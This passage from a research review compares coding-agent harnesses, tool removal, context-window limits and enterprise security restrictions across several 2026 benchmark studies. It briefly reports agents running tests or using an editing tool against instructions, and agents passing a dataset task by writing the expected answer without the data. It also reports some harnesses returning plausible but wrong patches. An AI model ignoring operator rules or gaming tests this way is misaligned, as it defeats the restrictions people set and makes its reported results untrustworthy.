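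Developers who complain about an editor often have in mind particular tasks that "only the terminal agent can do". Liu and Han looked for such tasks with the two Qwen models. They found 12 cases in which exactly one of two harnesses solved a task in each of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 cases, and the other harness succeeded the second time in 7, which is about what coin tosses would give. The sample is small, but it gives no sign of tasks that only one harness can do.

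### Claude outside Claude Code

The common complaint concerns Claude models, which developers can use both in Claude Code and in other companies' products. Anthropic might tune its models and its harness to each other, so that a Claude model performs worse in other harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 offers the best check, because Liu and Han connected it to all three harnesses through Anthropic's own interface. On 391 tasks from the larger set, it passed 95.1% in Claude Code, compared with 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, which puts Claude Code's advantage somewhere between 0 and 4 points. Pass rates this high leave little room for a larger advantage, but Claude Code had no lead on the hard tasks either, where there was room for one.

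DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better with DeepSeek's own command-line harness either. It passed 21 of the 45 hard tasks, within the range of the three general harnesses.

*PolyWorkBench* (2026) reports a much different result for Claude. On long office-style workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored 18.5 points lower in Codex, while GLM-5.1 varied by less than a point across four harnesses. The 22.5-point gap for Opus 4.8 is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation between runs. It could come from the kind of task or from running Claude in a harness that a competitor built around its own models. Liu and Han's result is more relevant to code repair. A developer who uses Claude for broader work inside another company's harness has more reason to suspect that the harness is lowering its performance.

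### A second comparison, on newer tasks

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reached similar conclusions on 642 longer tasks. They first repaired or discarded many faulty tasks from the original benchmark, so that a failure would more reliably mean a wrong solution. They then ran three models with freely available weights in the coding harnesses mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi.

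| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve nearly every task, so the small gaps between their scores in different harnesses are partly a ceiling effect. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in Pi, 29 in mini-SWE-agent and 32 in OpenCode. Zheng and colleagues also found a wider spread with their weaker model. Weaker models may depend more on the harness, or they may fail often enough for differences between harnesses to show.

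Dan and colleagues also estimated that the task accounted for about 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs of the same task. The model's share is small partly because all three models were strong, so these percentages wouldn't apply to a comparison that included a much weaker one.

The harnesses in these two studies are mature products or well-tested tools, while some of those in the studies with 20-point spreads are much less polished. Zheng and colleagues' lowest score came from a generic agent used as a baseline. A poor harness can clearly lower a model's pass rate, but the average difference among good ones is a few points at most. An employer's editor assistant is likely to be a mature product too, so a developer who sees it fail repeatedly should first suspect its settings, its environment or a bad match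 with the particular model.

### Bad matches between a model and a harness

The clearest example of a bad match is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. Liu and Han traced much of this gap to a limit on the length of a single response. When the model reached the limit in Claude Code, the harness prompted it to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its attempts ended there. All but one failed. In 32 of them, the assistant would have seemed to a developer to think for a long time and then stop without changing any of the project's files.

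This explanation is incomplete. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit and reran the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, but the increase could be due to chance. Adding Claude Code's prompt to continue helped even less.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same harness, OpenCode, led by 14 percentage points on the 45 hard tasks. It passed 27 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. On the larger set with the same model, the two were less than 2 points apart. A company that chose its harness by testing one model could therefore have the wrong harness for the next model it adopts, or even for easier tasks with the same model.

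The effect of a model's settings can also depend on the harness. Liu and Han switched off extended reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the model didn't work through problems before answering. Its pass rate on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but didn't fall in Claude Code or OpenCode. Editors and terminal agents often have different reasoning controls, and this result suggests that the same setting won't have the same effect on performance in each.

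An out-of-date harness seems to matter less. Claude Code's release from September 2025 passed 34 of the 45 hard tasks with Claude Opus 5, compared with 35 or 36 for the release a year later. Liu and Han also cite *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, which found that 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain in score on a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled. These tests give little sign that holding back updates makes the model worse at repairing code, though a company that does so may deny its developers new features.

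### Tokens and usage limits

Harnesses that solve the same number of tasks can still differ greatly in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the average attempt cost almost the same in all three harnesses.

Part of the difference comes from the text a harness puts before the conversation at every step. Liu and Han measured about 16,600 tokens of it in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens overall, because it took 141 steps per task against Claude Code's 104 and each step resent the whole growing conversation.

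An employer's usage limit can make such differences look like differences in ability, since a developer whose quota runs out halfway through a repair would have good reason to call the assistant weak. Liu and Han rescored finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, counting an attempt as failed if it had produced more than about 7,900 tokens of output. All three harnesses had originally passed about 83% of the larger set, but under the limit Claude Code passed 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. Agents might behave differently if the limit applied while they were working.

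Vats and Golev report a much larger token gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Qwen passed 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the others, while MiniMax passed 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. With 50 tasks, only MiniMax's 8-point difference came close to being distinguishable from chance.

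The 40-fold figure probably overstates the real gap. Goose's total is around 13,000 tokens per attempt with Qwen, or a little over 700 per turn, which is less than mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness in Liu and Han's study, sends in its first request. Goose's count may therefore omit text that it sent repeatedly, while the totals for the other two harnesses included it. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses count tokens differently but consider the ratio sound. A later version of Yao and colleagues' benchmark, which covered ten models and seven harnesses, shows no comparable gap. On its general tasks, OpenCode used at most 3.7 times as many tokens as Goose, and with two of the models it used fewer.

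### Waiting, and the way agents fail

Vats and Golev also counted idle turns, in which the agent neither changed a file nor ran a new command. OpenCode averaged about two per task, and Goose 0.2 to 0.3. Some idle turns may be useful because the model can use them to work out its next step, but each is another model request the developer has to wait for. If a turn takes 20 seconds, OpenCode's idle turns add about 40 seconds per task. A developer who is watching also has to check that the agent did nothing harmful.

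Benchmark pass rates don't record how long an assistant takes. Two assistants may both finish the `parse_date` repair, one in two minutes and the other in six, and both count as passes. The developer waiting at the editor may interrupt the slower one, which then fails in practice. Time limits have a similar effect. Vats and Golev stopped every attempt after 15 minutes, and OpenCode ran out of time on 5 of the 50 tasks with Qwen and 10 with MiniMax.

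The harnesses also tended to fail differently. OpenHands-SDK returned plausible but wrong solutions 6 times with Qwen and 8 times with MiniMax, while Goose and OpenCode never did so with either model. Vats and Golev think Goose tends to stop when it is stuck, while OpenHands-SDK keeps working towards an answer. They also describe OpenCode as the harness that runs out of time, but this is less convincing because their own counts put more of its failures in the same category as most of Goose's than in the category for running out of time.

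These patterns could affect how a developer judges a model. An agent that reports it couldn't solve a task looks less capable than one that returns a finished patch, until someone finds that the patch is wrong. If an employer's editor uses the cautious harness and the terminal agent uses the persistent one, the developer may prefer the terminal agent even though it doesn't produce more correct solutions.

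### When poor integration looks like poor ability

In Zheng and colleagues' most striking result, a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw solved 19.1% of 350 issues with a minimal adapter, the code that connects the agent to the benchmark, and 73.4% with a full one. The model and the issues were the same in both runs.

With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format that lists each altered line and its position. A wrong line number or a missing final line break can make a patch unusable, and 69.1% of the submissions failed to apply to the code. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly and then extracted the changes, which cut the share that failed to apply to below 1.5%. It also prepared the workspace and gave fuller instructions, so the change in format may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the minimal adapter's score of 19.1%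 mostly measured how well the model could write patches, and on its own would have made the model look like a poor programmer.

In the newer version of Yao and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode but 25.9 in Goose. Goose had no separate tool for reading text files, so models had to use the shell. In the runs the researchers inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, 68 of them attempts to read a file. Other models given the same tools used the shell. The bad calls affected only 33 tasks, so they explain just part of the gap. The researchers also found that in Goose, Qwen sometimes kept reconsidering details without ever writing down a plan or producing the required files.

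Ordinary installation problems can have the same effect. Dan and colleagues had to add missing system packages to some of the benchmark's machine images before Pi and OpenCode would install. Both harnesses also made agents use a different version of Node.js (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) than the grader used. In 13 attempts, the grader crashed on a component that an agent had rebuilt with the other version, and all 13 counted as failures.

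Such mismatches can arise in many ways on a company laptop, including from the difference in shell setup between VS Code's agent and a terminal. Researchers can search thousands of logs for the cause, but a developer usually sees only that one assistant failed and the other didn't.

### How far the results apply to a company's editor

None of these studies tested GitHub Copilot in VS Code or any other IDE assistant under an employer's restrictions. Vats and Golev describe Goose as an IDE agent, but ran it unattended in a sandbox, like the others. Nobody had to approve a command, and no administrator had disabled agent mode or limited the list of models. Liu and Han did block the internet, as some employers do, but supplied a local copy of the package downloads that a company's network might also block. The results therefore come from harnesses with few restrictions, and provide little evidence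 about what happens when somebody takes away tools or shortens the context window.

The tasks also differ from everyday work. Each benchmark issue comes with a written description and hidden tests, and the agent works alone until it stops. In an editor, the developer can select the relevant code, notice mistakes or correct the agent as it works. An editor harness might be better at using that help, but these experiments would not measure that advantage.

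A direct test would run one model in an employer's editor and in a terminal agent, first with both unrestricted and then with the employer's settings, and repeat each condition on several hundred tasks. A developer can run a much smaller version by repeating one failed task in a fresh copy of the project. Five attempts are usually enough, because an assistant with a 70% chance of success would fail all five only about 1 time in 400 (0.3⁵).

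## Experiments that remove tools or shorten the context

An IDE assistant may have fewer tools than a command-line agent, no way to run programs, or a smaller context window. Whole harnesses differ in all of these at once, so comparing them can't show which restriction makes repairs fail. Several experiments in 2026 tested the restrictions separately.

### Agents without their editing tools

Claude Code normally gives its model separate tools for reading, searching, editing and writing files, as well as a shell, and Codex has similar ones. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) compared these default tools with two smaller sets. One kept the shell but had no editing tools. The other had a single tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python or shell commands in a session that stays open between calls. To change a file with it, the model has to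 write a short program.

Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex used GPT-5.5. Both agents attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 SWE-bench repairs three times with each set of tools. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points between the tool sets, and none of the differences in the table below is statistically significant. Costs varied much more. The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of the two alternatives, which was the shell version for computation and the default tools for repairs.

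| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Repairs | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% (not significant) |
| Repairs | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

Yang and colleagues attribute part of Claude Code's extra cost on repairs to edit friction. With an editing tool, the model supplies the old and new text. Without one, it must also write code to open the file, find the passage, replace it and save the result. Claude wrote 39.9% more output tokens on repairs with the single tool, and the excess tended to be larger on tasks with longer edits.

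Failed runs account for most of the rest. On the 49 repairs that Claude Code usually passed with every set of tools, using the single tool cost only 4.1% more. The larger overall difference came from the other repairs, where an agent could work for a long time on a problem it never solved. Edit friction was still present in the successful runs, which used 44.2% more output tokens, but it added little to the total cost.

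Codex saved money on repairs partly by batching, or doing several operations in one tool call. In one repair, it used a single script for three searches that had taken three separate commands with the default tools. Its average fell from 22.9 tool calls per repair to 17.1. The number of requests to the model hardly changed, so the saving must have come from sending less text with each request. Codex's scripts often printed only the lines it needed, and the longest outputs shrank from about 40,000 characters to 17,000. Claude Code didn't batch its work this way and made slightly more tool calls than with the default tools.

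Codex has no setting that disables its editing tool, so the researchers could only instruct it not to use the tool. It mostly complied. In the logs they checked, it made 344 edits with the tool by default, compared with 7 in the shell version and 4 in the single-tool version.

In all three versions, the agents could still run code, including tests. The experiment therefore shows that a tool is redundant if the remaining ones can do its job, as a shell can for an editing tool. It doesn't show that an assistant would do as well if it couldn't run code. Employers also can't stop an agent from changing files just by removing its editing tool if it still has a shell.

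### Tools that only some models need

A tool that one model needs may be redundant for another. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with SWE-agent, a research harness, in which purpose-built tools raised the pass rate by 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell. Models have since become much better at using a shell, but weaker ones still benefit from purpose-built tools.

Fan and colleagues tested this by changing one component at a time in the harness they built. They used Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model. One change left the model with only a shell for working on the project. Another removed planning, a task list that the model updates and sees at every step. The table shows pass rates on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

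| Model | All tools and planning | No planning | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

The smallest model lost more than half of its successes when it had only a shell, because it kept calling tools that no longer existed. On a separate set of command-line tasks, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such a call. The largest Nemotron model did slightly better with only a shell, at about half the cost, because it could combine several steps in one command.

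Mistral's result depended on the kind of work. With only a shell, it ended 32.8% of its repair attempts without editing a file, versus 1.2% with all the tools. On the 89 command-line tasks, restricting it to the shell raised its pass rate from 37.1% to 43.8%. That difference is small for a single run of 89 tasks, but it makes sense because Mistral already used the shell for most of its actions on those tasks.

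Removing the file tools also removed some automatic checks, such as a search for errors after each edit to a Python file. The missing checks may therefore explain some of the lost successes.

Planning also helped the smallest model most. Without the task list, its median repair attempt lasted 5 steps instead of 40, and 68.6% of attempts ended without an edit. For the largest Nemotron model, planning lowered the pass rate by 2 points but cut the cost by about 30%, mainly because the model spent less time rechecking finished repairs. A company that runs a small model on its own servers therefore has more reason to worry about missing tools than one that uses a leading commercial model.

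### Agents that can't run commands

Comparing agents that run commands with Agentless can show what an assistant loses when it can't run anything. Agentless is a harness that takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault and then writing a patch, and never lets it run commands.

*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested six harnesses, including Agentless, with three small models that a company could run on its own hardware. Each combination attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified once. The table shows the number of tasks solved by Agentless and by the four harnesses with unrestricted shell access.

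| Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| OpenCode | 61 | 51 | 44 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| SWE-agent | 22 | 51 | 31 |
| Agentless | 39 | 23 | 17 |

For every model, Agentless solved 24 to 37 fewer tasks than the best harness. But it also differed from the other harnesses in ways unrelated to running commands. It typically made 4 requests to the model per task, while the median for the other four ranged from 23 to 169. Zhao and colleagues also had it write only one candidate patch and left out its usual patch-testing stage. The time and step limits differed between harnesses too. Any of these differences could explain the gap, as could giving the model fewer chances to read the code and reconsider.

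Being able to run commands didn't guarantee a better result either. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, Agentless solved 17 more tasks than SWE-agent, which got stuck or ran out of its allowance in 95% of its failed attempts.

In a cleaner test, *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changed only whether the agent could run the project's code. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 each attempted 200 repairs from SWE-bench. In one condition, the agents could run tests and scripts freely. In the other, the researchers told them not to and left out the packages the projects needed, but the agents could still search, read and edit files.

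The ban reduced the pass rate by an average of only 1.25 points. It also cut Claude Code's token use by more than half and roughly halved the time it took. Claude Code sometimes broke the rule, and its forbidden test runs gave it about four usable results per ten tasks. The researchers therefore repeated 100 of the tasks with the test commands blocked in Claude Code's settings. It solved 63, compared with 67 when it could run tests.

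These samples are too small to rule out a larger loss. Of Claude Code's 200 tasks in the main experiment, 15 passed only when it could run code and 11 passed only when it couldn't, so the true effect of the ban could be anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 3. Even a 7-point loss would be much smaller than the gap between Agentless and the best harnesses, so most of that gap probably has other causes.

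Lin and colleagues looked into why running code helped so little. On the tasks that the agents solved in both conditions, they nearly always found the right file without running anything. More than half of all attempts involved only one edit. When an agent failed a task in both conditions, its own tests had passed at some point in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex, so running them wrongly suggested that its code was correct.

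In the `parse_date` example, an agent under this ban could still open the file of sample dates and write code for both formats. Access to the project's files may therefore matter more for this kind of repair than the ability to run tests.

A pass rate also leaves out some of what the developer loses. The benchmark runs the tests itself, so a correct patch counts as a full success even if the assistant never tested it, though a developer would still have to.

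The tasks may also have made the ban look less harmful than it would be at work, because they come from well-known open-source projects such as Django, which the models probably saw in training. The agents rarely wrote identical patches in both conditions, so they weren't simply reproducing memorised fixes. But general knowledge of a project could still make tests less necessary, and the models would not have that knowledge of a company's private code.

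Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, found a similar pattern with a milder restriction. They told two models not to create new test files but still let them run code. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer of 500 tasks, while DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner used 33% fewer and solved 9 fewer. Neither loss was statistically significant, although the data for Kimi are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points.

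Running code seems to matter much more when reading it can't reveal the answer. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compares a chat version and an agent version of machine-learning tasks, in which the model has to build a program that makes accurate predictions from data. In the chat version, the model received a description of the task and the data and wrote a complete script, then the harness ran it and reported any errors. In the agent version, the model could explore the data, run its own experiments and revise its work.

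With the strongest models, the agent version did much better, and this was the largest effect in the study. Elaborate search strategies and teams of agents added little or nothing. The agent version could both access files and run code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. But a model can't tell how accurate a predictor will be without training and testing it, whereas it can often fix a date parser by reading the code. Blocking execution would therefore probably hurt a data-science team more than it would hurt developers fixing small bugs.

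### How a context window fills

The context window holds tool descriptions and the model's own replies as well as instructions, files and command output, so a small window can fill within a few steps. The harness then has to remove something or stop. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) describes a run in which a single tool result was 26,684 characters long. At about four characters per token, that result would take up a third of a 20,480-token window. Liu and Han measured about 16,600 tokens of opening text in Claude Code, which would leave fewer than 4,000 tokens of that window for the whole repair.

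Lewis compared two ways of handling this in one harness. The ordinary version kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full, even if the repair was unfinished. The modified version began shortening old tool results once the window was half full. It kept the latest four in full and cut older ones to their beginning and end, keeping less text the older they were. In the run with the long tool result, it eventually gave the model only 512 of the 26,684 characters.

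The modified version also detected stalled work, such as a model repeating a failed command or rereading files without making an edit, and prompted the model to try something else. A few other rules corrected badly formed test commands and limited the output from project setup.

The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, attempted the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with three window sizes. The table shows how many it solved.

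| Context window | Ordinary version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

In the ordinary version, the model lost 59 of its 102 solved tasks when the window shrank from the largest size to the smallest. The modified version recovered 29, about half. The gain at 43,008 tokens falls just short of statistical significance, and the changes made no difference with the largest window. The modified version also helped three other models with the smallest window. Devstral improved most, from 22 solved tasks to 53.

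The experiment didn't test the changes separately, but shortening old results probably accounted for most of the extra successes. It was used in 140 of the 169 modified runs with the smallest context window, while the response to stalled work was used in only 31. The modified version succeeded more often because it let the model continue, whereas the ordinary runs often stopped when they ran out of context. It therefore also took twice as many steps and more than three times as long.

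Few developers would use a harness as crude as the ordinary version, since products such as Claude Code and OpenCode condense a long conversation instead of stopping. The gain of 29 tasks reflects how badly the ordinary version handles a full context window, so it probably overstates the difference a developer would notice between two good products.

### How much a smaller window costs

Fan and colleagues tested context window sizes closer to those of commercial products. They compared a harness that stops when the window is full with several ways of condensing the conversation. One replaced old tool results with short placeholders. Another had the model summarise the older part. A third combined the two, using placeholders first and summarising only if the conversation was still too long.

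The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified. The first number in each cell is for the harness that stops, and the second is for the combined method.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4% → 21.2% | 20.8% → 25.8% | 24.0% → 24.8% | 24.8% → 25.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4% → 42.2% | 34.0% → 41.8% | 39.6% → 43.4% | 40.2% → 44.0% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4% → 55.6% | 29.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 66.8% | 59.8% → 65.8% |
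| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 12.6% → 63.8% | 52.8% → 66.0% | 66.2% → 68.6% | 67.4% → 68.6% |

With the smallest window, the harness that stops when the context overflows lost 78.7% of its runs this way, and all four models scored almost equally low. The largest Nemotron model scored lower than the smallest. A developer who tried the models only in that harness could easily conclude that the stronger ones weren't worth paying for. Condensing the conversation helped the stronger models most, because they could solve many more of the tasks once they had room to finish.

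When the harness condensed the conversation, the size of the context window mattered much less. Shrinking the window from 128,000 tokens to 64,000, about what Copilot Chat offered in December 2024, lowered each model's score by less than 3 points. At 32,000 tokens, the largest Nemotron model lost about 10 points and Mistral about 5. Each figure comes from one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

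The condensing method made little difference to the pass rate, although the combined method was usually the cheapest. In some versions, the harness saved the removed text and gave the model a tool for retrieving it. The models rarely used the tool, and it didn't improve their results. Most old search results and test logs are probably useless once the model has acted on them.

Work in an editor may depend more than these benchmarks do on what the harness removes from the context. In the benchmarks, the model receives all its instructions at the start, and Fan and colleagues' harness always kept that opening text in full. A developer often adds instructions along the way, such as not to change a certain file. A later summary may drop such an instruction, and a benchmark with no instructions added along the way wouldn't detect the problem.

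## Experiments that run agents under enterprise security restrictions

Many employers restrict the computer as well as the assistant by withholding administrator rights, making system folders read-only and limiting which websites programs can reach. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much such restrictions hinder coding agents with their benchmark, Boundary-Bench. They ran twelve model-harness pairs on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times at each of three levels of restriction, for 9,612 scored trials.

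*Terminal-Bench* describes tasks that each have their own environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests. Many are closer to system administration than to fixing a bug, such as building a graphics program from source or setting up a web server. The Anthropic models ran in Claude Code, the OpenAI models in Codex and Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build. The other four models ran in Terminus-2, a general harness.

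### Installing a package at each level

Take again the `parse_date` test that needs a missing time-zone package.

At the open level, the agent runs as root, the account with full administrator rights. It can change any file and reach any website, so `apt-get install` works.

At the non-root level, the agent has an ordinary user account. The same command fails because installing software for the whole machine requires administrator rights. Running it with `sudo`, which normally grants those rights, also fails. The agent can still download the package from any website and install it in its own folder.

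The strict level also limits file and network access. Davidovich and colleagues call it "NIST-derived high" because it draws on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards body. The agent can write only to the project folder, temporary folders and a few caches, so it gets an error if it tries to copy a program into `/usr/local/bin`, the usual place for shared tools. All network traffic passes through a filter that allows 205 domains. These include GitHub and PyPI, the main source of Python packages, so the time-zone package would still download. The filter blocks CRAN, the main source of packages for the statistics language R, and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. A request to either returns a "403" error with no explanation.

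The file and network limits arrive together at the strict level, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Losses in success and increases in cost

Boundary-Bench compares each pair's results under restrictions with its own results at the open level. It reports the change in success rate in percentage points and the change in cost as a percentage of the open-level cost. Grok 4.5, for example, passed 82.0% of its open trials and 74.9% of its strict ones, a change of −7.1 points. Its cost for one pass through the 89 tasks rose 167.3%, from $46.20 at the open level to $123.49 at the strict level.

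| Model | Success, open | Success, strict | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | −9.7 points | +29.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 67.8% | −11.2 points | +18.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 63.3% | −15.7 points | +23.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 65.2% | −12.3 points | +34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 63.3% | −11.6 points | +33.0% |
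| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | −18.3 points | +21.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 55.8% | −17.6 points | +30.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 54.7% | −17.6 points | +46.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 44.2% | −15.4 points | +35.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 40.4% | −16.5 points | +34.4% |

Every pair solved fewer tasks and cost more. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest increase in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase in cost (16.0%) and nearly the largest drop in success. Because Luna solved fewer tasks, its cost per solved task rose by about 55%.

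Scores from an unrestricted test can therefore mislead a company choosing a model. Claude Opus 4.8 led Claude Sonnet 5 by 1.5 points at the open level and by 8.2 points at the strict level. With only three trials per task, though, the exact order of the pairs is uncertain. The standard deviation between repetitions of the same pair ranged from 0.5 to 4.8 points.

Removing administrator rights, the mildest restriction, caused most of the drop in success. Across the twelve pairs, the average success rate fell from 73.7% to 61.4% when agents lost those rights (the non-root level), and to 59.4% when file and network limits were added (the strict level). Four pairs scored slightly higher at the strict level than at the non-root level, probably by chance. An employer that withholds administrator rights but leaves the network open may therefore already be causing most of the loss.

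In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, removing an agent's editing tools did much less harm, because the agent could edit files through the shell instead. An agent without administrator rights has no such substitute and has to find another way to do the task.

### Impossible tasks and harder ones

Some of the failures don't reflect the agents' ability, because a strict enough rule can make a task impossible. To check for this, Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's human-written solution at the strict level, and it still worked for 50 of the 89 tasks. For another 32, they wrote a different solution that obeyed the rules and passed the tests. The other seven tasks have no solution at that level.

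Six of the seven tasks instruct the agent to put something in a read-only folder. One of them asks for the graphics program POV-Ray in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh asks the agent to count the tokens in a dataset that only Hugging Face hosts. In 13 trials, agents still passed this task by writing the expected number without obtaining the data, because the test checked only for the number. They may have memorised it in training.

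No agent can solve the seven impossible tasks unless the task or the policy changes, for example by allowing one more website or letting the program be stored in the project folder. The 32 tasks with new solutions are still possible, but not in the usual way. In one, the usual solution installs a compiler as root and uses it to build a text-classification tool, but the agent can install a ready-made version from PyPI instead. In another, the usual solution downloads packages from a blocked site, but the machine already has everything the task needs.

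On the 82 tasks left after excluding the seven impossible ones, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, about half the drop on the full set. The pairs still differed, with success falling 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 and 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5.

The 65.1% reflects a correction to five tests that had checked for a tool only in a location that requires administrator rights to change, although the tasks only required the tool to work. In one task, agents built the database program SQLite correctly in the project folder but failed every strict trial. After Davidovich and colleagues changed the test to check that folder too, 80.6% of those trials passed. The scores for individual pairs come from the original tests, so they slightly overstate the losses.

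A company could make the same error when it evaluates assistants. If its acceptance script expects a tool in a system folder, an agent that installs the tool correctly elsewhere will appear to have failed.

### How the extra failures happen

Davidovich and colleagues sorted the failed runs on the 82 possible tasks by when they ended. A run counts as a timeout if it used at least 95% of the time allowed, and as an early stop if it was among the shortest tenth of runs on that task. Any other failure counts as a wrong solution.

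| Level | Success | Timeout | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strict | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Of the 7.4-point drop in success, timeouts account for 4.4 points, wrong solutions for 2.7 and early stops for 0.3. Davidovich and colleagues conclude that agents under restriction keep struggling and don't give up more often. Their categories can't quite establish this, because they sort runs only by elapsed time. An agent that works for half the allowed time and then reports that it can't continue is counted as a wrong solution. The figures do show that few agents quit at the first obstacle.

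The four models in Terminus-2 produced most of the extra timeouts, while the extra failures from the Codex pairs were almost all wrong solutions finished within the time limit. A developer would notice a timeout as a long wait but might miss a wrong solution until somebody used the code.

In one task, agents had to run a statistical analysis with an R package. In 31 of 36 strict trials, the request to CRAN's main sites returned a 403 error. The agents tried other sites until they found the package in a permitted Ubuntu repository, and nearly all of them computed correct results. Every trial still failed, because each agent had set the package's location only in its own script. When the test opened a new R session, R couldn't find the package, and a colleague who ran the project later would have the same problem.

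Nearly all the harm was to the 32 tasks whose usual solution breaks at the strict level. Success on those tasks dropped from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose usual solution still works, it dropped from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be due to chance. The two groups were about equally hard without restrictions, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference. Costs at the strict level were 2.59 times those at the open level for the first group and 1.14 times for the second.

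Before buying anything, an employer can use this result by repeating the known solutions to a sample of finished jobs on a restricted machine and seeing which fail. An agent is likely to become slower, more expensive and less reliable on those jobs.

To find out what the added money was spent on, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks at the open and strict levels. Under the strict level, success stayed at 84% on a task that involves building a compiler but fell from 90% to 29% on one that involves training an image classifier. The median cost roughly tripled on both. In 97% of the strict runs with added cost, the agent had abandoned a blocked route and built its tools from source or found substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. A company that looked only at the compiler task's success rate would miss the increase in cost.

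### Blocked downloads and repeated attempts

Of the 2,051 strict trials with complete logs, 675 contained a blocked action, fewer than these losses might suggest. Network blocks made up 90.5% of all blocked actions, mainly because they were repeated within trials. Trials with any network blocks had 10.5 of them on average, while trials with any blocks on administrator rights had 1.4. About 62% of the network blocks were repeat attempts to reach a destination that had already been blocked in the same trial. Some of these were probably automatic, since package installers retry by default.

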